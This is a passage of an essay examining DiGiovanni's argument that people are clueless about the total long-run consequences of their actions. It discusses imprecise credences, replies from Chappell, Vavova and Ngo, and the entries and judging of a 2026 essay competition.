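Lewis reasonably replies that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, and that they can matter a great deal. If a donor's range for her reliability runs from 0.51 to 0.60, she should follow her intuition, but if she lowers the bottom of the range to 0.49, she can no longer say whether to follow it. Few people could explain why their range should start at 0.51 rather than 0.49. Lewis thinks precise credences are much less sensitive to such choices, because a small change in the weights usually changes the average only slightly.

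Rinard agrees that it seems arbitrary to say exactly where a range begins, just as it is arbitrary to say where red turns into orange. She suggests reading a range as an incomplete description. Saying that the donor's credence lies between 0.45 and 0.60 rules out the numbers outside the range, without claiming that every number inside it remains open. On this reading, a range that includes 0.5 doesn't prove that the donor has no view, because a more detailed description might show that her credence is definitely above 0.5.

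DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a range are vague, but thinks choosing them is still less arbitrary than choosing one number. This seems right when the range extends well beyond 0.5 on both sides, because moving its ends a little then makes no difference. When the range only just includes 0.5, it may be vague whether the donor has a view.

DiGiovanni's conclusion also requires more than the arbitrariness of averages. If every reasonable way of averaging put the donor's reliability between 0.51 and 0.60, she would have no reason to choose any particular figure, but she would still know that her intuition was better than a coin toss. To show that the intuition's value is indeterminate, he has to show that some reasonable averages fall below 0.5. In the simple argument for averaging, this means giving the donor a reason to take *b*, the probability that her intuition points away from the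 truth, as seriously as *a*.

### Whether lack of access makes intuitions misleading

A complete lack of access would rule out this reason, although DiGiovanni's 2025 essay suggests that lack of access provides it. If no information about the far future can reach the donor, her intuition is independent of which option is better. Pedersen and Wheeler's condition then implies that the intuition cannot dilate her credence, and she should believe exactly what she believed before.

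This is true even if she is biased towards acting. Her intuition would have favoured acting just as often if acting were worse, so it gives her no evidence about this case. Her prior stays the same, whether it was 0.5 or a range from 0.3 to 0.7.

Reversing an intuition that is right only 40% of the time would give the right answer 60% of the time. A donor who is wrong that consistently must be responding to something connected with the truth. Lack of access to the mechanisms removes such connections, so it makes the donor less likely to do either better or worse than chance.

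Patchy access better explains why an intuition's reliability might be indeterminate. Suppose the donor judges programmes largely by whether they will increase the population, and is fairly good at telling which ones will. Her intuition might be right 60% of the time if larger populations make the far future better, and 40% of the time if they make it worse. She knows something about the early part of the causal chain, but not whether a later part reverses the effect. If she has reasons to think larger populations are better and reasons to think they are worse, and cannot weigh them against each other, she cannot say whether her reliability is above 50%.

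So lack of access can help DiGiovanni's case only if the donor has access to some of the relevant facts and has conflicting reasons about how the missing facts would change the significance of the ones she has. The skewed samples of considerations that he describes elsewhere could have a similar effect, since they also consist of real information that reaches people selectively. Both are more specific reasons for systematic error than lack of access is, but neither shows how large the error might be.

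If access is very poor, the error is probably small. Suppose the donor's reliability is between 0.495 and 0.505. With 100 units at stake, proposal A's expected advantage is between −1 and +1 when her intuition favours it, so the sponsor's 2 units are enough to make A the better choice. But longtermists usually think the long-run stakes are vastly greater than the direct benefits. With 100,000 units at stake, the same range of reliability gives an advantage between −1,000 and +1,000, and the 2 units are no longer enough to determine which proposal is better. For a donor who accepts such stakes, poor access solves the problem only if it makes her reliability exactly 0.5.

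None of this affects DiGiovanni's other argument, that an intuition may carry too little weight to settle a choice even if it is better than chance. The experts in Otis's study were right 65% of the time about short-term results. If all that skill carried over to the far future, it would settle the choice for a donor whose prior ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, but not for one whose prior ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

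## Where the line falls between trusted and untrusted judgement

An argument for distrusting intuitions about the far future can easily undermine everyday judgements too. Nobody foresees all the effects of changing jobs or having a child, and nobody can show from scratch that their own memory is reliable. If DiGiovanni's reasoning also implied that people should stop trusting these judgements, most would conclude that it was wrong. He therefore needs to draw a line between everyday judgements and judgements about total consequences, and justify where he draws it.

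### Reasons to doubt a belief

The philosopher Katia Vavova, who has written about evolutionary arguments against morality, distinguishes between having no independent reason to think you are reliable and having good reason to think you are mistaken.

If people had to give up every belief for which they lacked an independent reason, they would have almost none left. For example, someone who tests her memory has to rely on it to remember the results. Vavova thinks people should revise a belief when they have a good reason to think it is mistaken, as when someone learns that red lighting has been making white walls look red.

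If no facts about the far future could have shaped a donor's intuition about it, she has a good reason to give that intuition no weight, though no reason to prefer the opposite one. This lack of access is a more serious problem than a lack of confirmation, to which she could reply that nobody has independently confirmed her memory either.

Conflicting reasons are a third case. In a comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, Robi Rahman argued that people who know which way their estimates are biased can correct them and stop being clueless. DiGiovanni replied that his information points in several directions and that it is ambiguous how to combine it. He called this "fundamentally different from 'no update'".

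Suppose a cook's scale shows 500 grams of flour. She knows that a weak spring makes it read too high and that rust makes it read too low, but not how large either error is. She therefore doesn't know which way to correct the reading, and she shouldn't assume that the errors cancel out. If each could be as much as 100 grams, the flour weighs between 400 and 600 grams. She can be sure she has enough for a recipe that needs at least 300 grams, but not for one that needs at least 490.

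Vavova also points out that people need some assumptions about a subject to show that they are likely to be wrong about it. Someone who sets aside every moral belief cannot show that evolution has led people away from the moral truth, because she no longer has any idea what that truth is. Similarly, evidence that donors are biased towards acting shows the direction of the bias, but only someone who knows something about whether acting is better can say that it leads them away from the truth. People with no access at all would therefore also have no grounds for calling their intuitions misleading.

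DiGiovanni thinks that biases in how people discover hypotheses do most damage to judgements about total consequences, because those judgements depend unusually heavily on considerations nobody has thought of. He says he is not recommending radical doubt about all beliefs just because people are biased.

### Hard questions and hopeless ones

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Richard Chappell compares DiGiovanni's argument to radical scepticism. No argument can force a determined sceptic to accept that the past was real or that it is any guide to the future. Chappell thinks people only need to decide whether the sceptic's arguments should change their own minds, and don't have to persuade the sceptic. He would rather people used their best judgement than suspended it.

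Chappell is more confident that DiGiovanni's conclusion is false than that the premises are all true. For example, he thinks people can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be worse for the world than not starting one. If the premises entail the conclusion, they cannot all be true when it is false. Someone who is 95% sure that Chappell is right about nuclear war can therefore be at most 5% confident that all three premises are true. Even someone who knows of no such counterexample, and thinks each premise is 80% likely independently of the others, should be only about 51% confident that all three are true.

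DiGiovanni answers earlier versions of this objection by denying that people can directly perceive which action has better total consequences. Which action is better depends on the balance of those consequences, so a person's confidence about it has to come from what she knows about them. A shareholder can see that a factory is on fire, but whether the company made a profit that year depends on all its accounts. She might still be confident of a loss if the factory was most of the business. In the nuclear case, people know that a war could kill billions, but they disagree about how much of the war's total effect those deaths would make up.

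A commenter on Chappell's essay imagined an "Anti-Richard" who has the same evidence as Chappell but thinks starting a nuclear war would be good overall. Anti-Richard argues that survivors might be more peaceful, or that a better civilisation might replace humanity. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement more than Anti-Richard's, or more than a coin toss. Chappell replied that someone could ask the same about people who expect the future to be unlike the past. No neutral procedure settles such disputes, so people have to examine the claims and judge which are more credible.

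This is a fair point about procedures, because even someone who suspends judgement has to decide which reasons are good enough. But she can decline to rank total consequences without becoming a radical sceptic. She can still cook dinner and keep promises, whereas a person who stopped expecting the future to resemble the past couldn't plan a meal.

Chappell also distinguishes epistemic difficulty from cluelessness. He often finds it very hard to tell what would be best, but he remains open to finding out and thinks other people could reasonably reach a view. He uses "cluelessness" to mean that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate. He thinks it is far too early to conclude that we are clueless about the effects of our actions.

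In July 2026, a reader asked DiGiovanni whether humans would always be clueless. He replied in August that people are probably clueless now about every pair of actions, but that this could change with much more evidence and better models. His disagreement with Chappell is therefore mainly about what to believe in the meantime. Chappell thinks people can often form a tentative but reasonable view, while DiGiovanni thinks picking a side would be arbitrary.

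Chappell also argues from the effects people can foresee. If nobody has any idea what an action will do in the long run, he says, its long-run effects give no reason for or against it, and saving a child's life remains a reason to act. He supports this with an example from Caspar Hare. Someone cannot rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, even if $20 is added to either. Two bags each hold a ticket for one of the holidays, but she does not know which ticket is in which bag. One bag also contains $20. Hare thinks she should take the bag with the money, although she knows she could not rank the two options if she looked inside.

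The example works because she has no more reason to expect the Alps in one bag than in the other. The long-run effects of bed nets lack this symmetry, since the reasons for thinking them good differ from the reasons for thinking them bad. Chappell accepts that conflicting considerations make matters "less straightforward". He mentions the claim that clearing forests for factory farms might reduce suffering overall by leaving fewer insects, and says that weighing such claims takes a judgement call. The argument from foreseeable effects therefore covers Greaves's simple cluelessness but not her complex cluelessness.

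For the harder cases, Chappell proposes a principle he calls Value Correlation. Actions that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run, although there are many exceptions. He considers this common sense, somewhat like expecting the future to resemble the past.

Even a weak correlation could settle the donor's choice. Suppose it meant that bed nets had a 51% chance of improving the far future by 100,000 units of value and a 49% chance of worsening it by the same amount. The expected long-run benefit would be 2,000 units, a thousand times the 2 units from the lives saved directly. But if the chance of improvement were 49%, she would expect a loss of 2,000 units, so she needs to know that the correlation is positive.

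Researchers could test the principle over several decades by checking whether programmes that look good after one year still look good after twenty. A positive result would support the principle only for the period studied. It is also unclear whose short-run welfare counts. The commenter pointed out that humans cause enormous suffering to farmed animals. If this makes a growing human population bad in the short run, the principle would count against saving lives, a conclusion Chappell does not draw.

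### DiGiovanni's threshold

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects, in DiGiovanni's summary, that people making fairly simple decisions also lack precise models and fail to think of some possible outcomes. They are presumably not clueless about those decisions, so it is unclear why the same problems should make them clueless about total consequences.

DiGiovanni accepts that the problems are of the same kind but thinks they differ in severity. Everyone has to reason with a model that leaves out many details. Judgement fails when the ranking of two actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in those details. If one action is better under every reasonable way of filling them in, a person can prefer it however much her model leaves out.

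Suppose someone is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination for her own health, and expects a benefit of 5 units. The vaccination might also cause an undiscovered harm of 1,000 units, and she can only put the chance of this between one in a million and one in a thousand. Its expected value is then between 4 and 4.999 units. She should have the vaccination whichever estimate is right, even though her highest estimate of that chance is a thousand times her lowest.

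Even a much narrower range could leave the donor without an answer. With 100,000 units at stake, a chance of between 49% and 51% that bed nets improve the far future is too imprecise. Whether the same rule gives a ranking, as it does in one case but not the other, therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how much people know.

DiGiovanni's argument allows a person to say that a vaccination is better for her health, but not that it has better total consequences. This limit applies to everyday actions as well as unusual ones, because even a vaccination affects who meets whom and which children are born, and may also have less symmetrical effects on the far future. Someone who cared only about total consequences would have no justified preference about the vaccination or about lunch. DiGiovanni avoids this result because he thinks people have other reasons for acting. The objection that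 the argument undermines ordinary decisions therefore still applies to a strict impartial altruist.

The threshold also depends on which ways of filling in a model are reasonable. If the chance of serious harm from the vaccine could be as high as 1%, its expected value could be as low as −5 units, and the threshold would rule out a judgement about it too. People exclude such figures because they know a lot about vaccines, but there is no exact point where a figure stops being reasonable. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question session, DiGiovanni said that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences. He suggested starting as a precise reasoner would, and keeping every probability distribution when choosing one seems arbitrary.

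The line therefore depends partly on intuitions about what is arbitrary. This doesn't make the argument self-defeating, because those intuitions are about evidence people have now and can examine and discuss, not about events thousands of years away. The intuitions could still be wrong. Two careful people might disagree about whether the donor's range includes 49% or starts above 50%, and she can rank the charities in the second case.

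After the essay competition that invited critics to attack his argument, DiGiovanni repeated that he sees only a difference of degree between predicting local events and predicting total consequences. One entrant had argued that people who trust geopolitical forecasts already accept evidence from imperfect analogies, so they can also form credences about the far future. The threshold allows this, but those credences may not be precise enough to rank two actions.

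### The train to Arbitraryland

If the difference is one of degree, critics can ask how much worse a case has to be before judgement fails. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an August 2026 entry in the competition, turns this question into a short story. In Arbitraryland, people's views about how to do the most good are no better justified than the opposite views. Passengers on the train want to stay on as long as they can without crossing the border, but nobody announces the border and they disagree about where it is.

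Each station is a choice. The first is whether to press a button that is guaranteed to make humanity vanish. The next two are whether to stop a hostile superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity, and whether to stop a group of bioengineers from trying to do so with a pandemic. Later stations include preventing an American nuclear first strike on Russia and persuading the United States to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The first choice that real people might face is whether to try to convince the American government to take the existential risk from nuclear weapons more seriously.

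The author uses the early stations to argue against what the essay calls unconditional cluelessness, the view that nobody could justify any such preference even in an imaginary situation. Expansive cluelessness is the more modest view that people alive today can hardly ever justify one in situations they may actually face. The author thinks DiGiovanni means expansive cluelessness, and his August comment about better evidence supports this reading.

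Preventing an attempt to destroy humanity is not always safer, because people who survived it might be better prepared for the next one. The story compares this to forest fires, where putting out small fires can make later ones worse. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from later dangers if the attempt is prevented. Surviving a failed attempt could lower that risk to 10% by making people more careful, or raise it to 25% by weakening them, and nobody can justify a narrower range.

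| Chance that the attempt would succeed | Reduction in total extinction risk from stopping it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 71 to 72.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 35 to 42.5 points |
| 10% | −1 to +12.5 points |
| 1% | −9.1 to +5.8 points |

Stopping the attempt clearly reduces the risk in the first two rows. The range first includes zero when the chance of success falls to about 11%. This threshold would be about 6% if survivors' later risk were at best 15% instead of 10%, and about 16% if it were at best 5%. Nobody can say exactly where judgement fails, but in all three versions it works at 50% and fails at 1%.

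The story's main character, Tony, always gets off well before the first realistic station, though she doesn't know exactly where she should. She gives further reasons to doubt the later ones. For example, work on nuclear risk could take attention away from AI, and rivals might see an American programme to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat. She may even get off before the station about a first strike on Russia, because a rebuilt civilisation might be better at avoiding later wars. Chappell's example of something people can reasonably judge is therefore close to the point where Tony thinks judgement fails.

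A commenter objected that the early cases are easy only because they describe an action by its long-run consequences. If the button were just labelled as causing a catastrophe, and nobody knew whether the label was true, the case would no longer be clear. The author replied that stopping the hostile AI doesn't have a guaranteed outcome either, since the AI might fail anyway. The commenter answered that this case works only to the extent that people already have some idea of the long-run value of stopping the AI.

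The objection seems right about the first station and partly right about the next. DiGiovanni distinguishes outcome robustness, where bringing about a particular outcome would make the world better overall, from implementation robustness, where an action promotes that outcome without causing other effects that outweigh it. From the second station on, the story assumes that human extinction would be bad, so it tests only implementation robustness. If a donor could only narrow the chance that extinction would be bad to between 40% and 90%, with equal stakes either way, she could not rank pressing even the guaranteed extinction button against leaving it alone.

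The essay still shows that a successful counterexample would need a realistic pair of actions, one of which people can justify preferring to the other. Its author asks whether there is really no such pair, but doesn't offer one. Critics could start with a clear case and add one realistic complication at a time, to see which one first makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Whether better theory could move the line

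If people lack only a good theory, the line may move as they learn more. Ngo asked DiGiovanni whether they would still be clueless about founding movements for AI safety if they understood social and political change about as well as twentieth-century economists understood the economy. DiGiovanni said they would, because a movement that made the far future better would be too unlike the cases the theory covered.

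During questions, Ben West suggested a theory that was about as good but covered movements trying to shape powerful new technologies. DiGiovanni suspected this would not be enough either, though he found it hard to imagine exactly what such a theory would be like.

A theory can make a complicated subject manageable by leaving out most of the detail. DiGiovanni accepts this, but adds that people must also be able to do the calculations. An equation describing every particle in the universe would not help a donor who couldn't work out what it implied about bed nets.

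He leaves open whether some of the missing information is permanently out of reach. It could concern parts of reality with no causal connection to ours, or anyone who might be simulating our world. He thinks even very advanced AI might not solve the problem if the best starting probabilities are themselves imprecise. These possibilities matter only to people who give moral weight to such distant places or think their choices could affect them. Someone concerned only with the future of life on Earth might have a better chance of finding a good enough theory.

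West offered some evidence that people's understanding is becoming more stable. DiGiovanni's best example of a clear reversal was the discovery that people who give up beef may eat more chicken, which harms more animals because chickens are much smaller. West had known about this problem for many years, and about the danger of drawing attention to risky technology since around 2015. He sees these as known risks that people estimated badly. In his experience, discussions among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, are now mostly more precise versions of those from 2016, with few completely new ideas.

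DiGiovanni replied that people often knew of these dangers only in outline and gave them too little weight because they had not worked out how the harm would happen. If so, they need more detail about what they already know as well as new ideas. West acknowledged that the lack of new ideas could also mean that people are bad at finding them. A donor who doesn't know how hard people have looked can't tell whether they have found most of the important considerations.

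A donor who expects better theories might save her money or pay for research. Either choice may be sensible on other grounds, but preferring it for its total consequences requires the same kind of comparison as choosing between the two charities. Research can speed up dangerous technology, and saved money can pay for harmful projects.

### The competition's results

None of the 76 essays in the 2026 competition won the special prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding contribution, which the judges left open for later work. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni wrote it, Clifton contributed many of its main points, and Mogensen had published his own defence of cluelessness.

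The essay that won first prize accepts imprecise credences but argues that people can still rule out some actions. Suppose a donor's evidence leaves two sets of probabilities open. Project A is worth +10 units under the first and −10 under the second, while project B is worth the reverse. Project C is worth −2 under both. She cannot rank either A or B against C. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, her expected value is 0 under both sets, which is better than C's −2. So she can justify preferring the coin toss to C without knowing whether A or B is better.

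If this reasoning is correct, some pairs of options can be compared, even by someone who accepts most of DiGiovanni's framework. One judge doubted that people could identify such actions in practice, and that someone with imprecise credences has to prefer the coin toss. The judge also thought that if an action is terrible under one reasonable set of probabilities, being best under another is only a weak reason to choose it. Real choices are rarely as neat as the example, since a donor would need to know that C is worse than the mixture under every set of probabilities she cannot rule out.

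Magnus Vinding, who had made a similar suggestion in an earlier comment, wrote *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place. He objects to a sharp line because one set of probabilities that ranks the actions differently can turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposes allowing degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by half the ranges' combined width.

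Suppose one charity's expected value lies between 45 and 55 units and another's between 35 and 45. Their midpoints differ by 10 and their half-widths add up to 10, so the score is 1. Any higher score means the ranges don't overlap. If the ranges are instead 0 to 100 and −10 to 90, the midpoints still differ by 10, but the score falls to 0.1. Under Vinding's measure, this would be a weak preference for the first charity, whereas the sharp rule might give no ranking.

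The judges found the idea interesting but questioned whether it would help in practice. One noted that whether to prefer an option seems to be a yes-or-no question. Another doubted that people could state the ends of their ranges precisely enough to calculate even a degree of preference. In the example with wide ranges, lowering the top of the first charity's range from 100 to 70 changes the score from 0.1 to about −0.06, so the donor would now weakly prefer the other charity. With the narrow ranges, lowering the top from 55 to 52 cuts the same share of the first charity's range but leaves the score at 1, so she would still favour the first.
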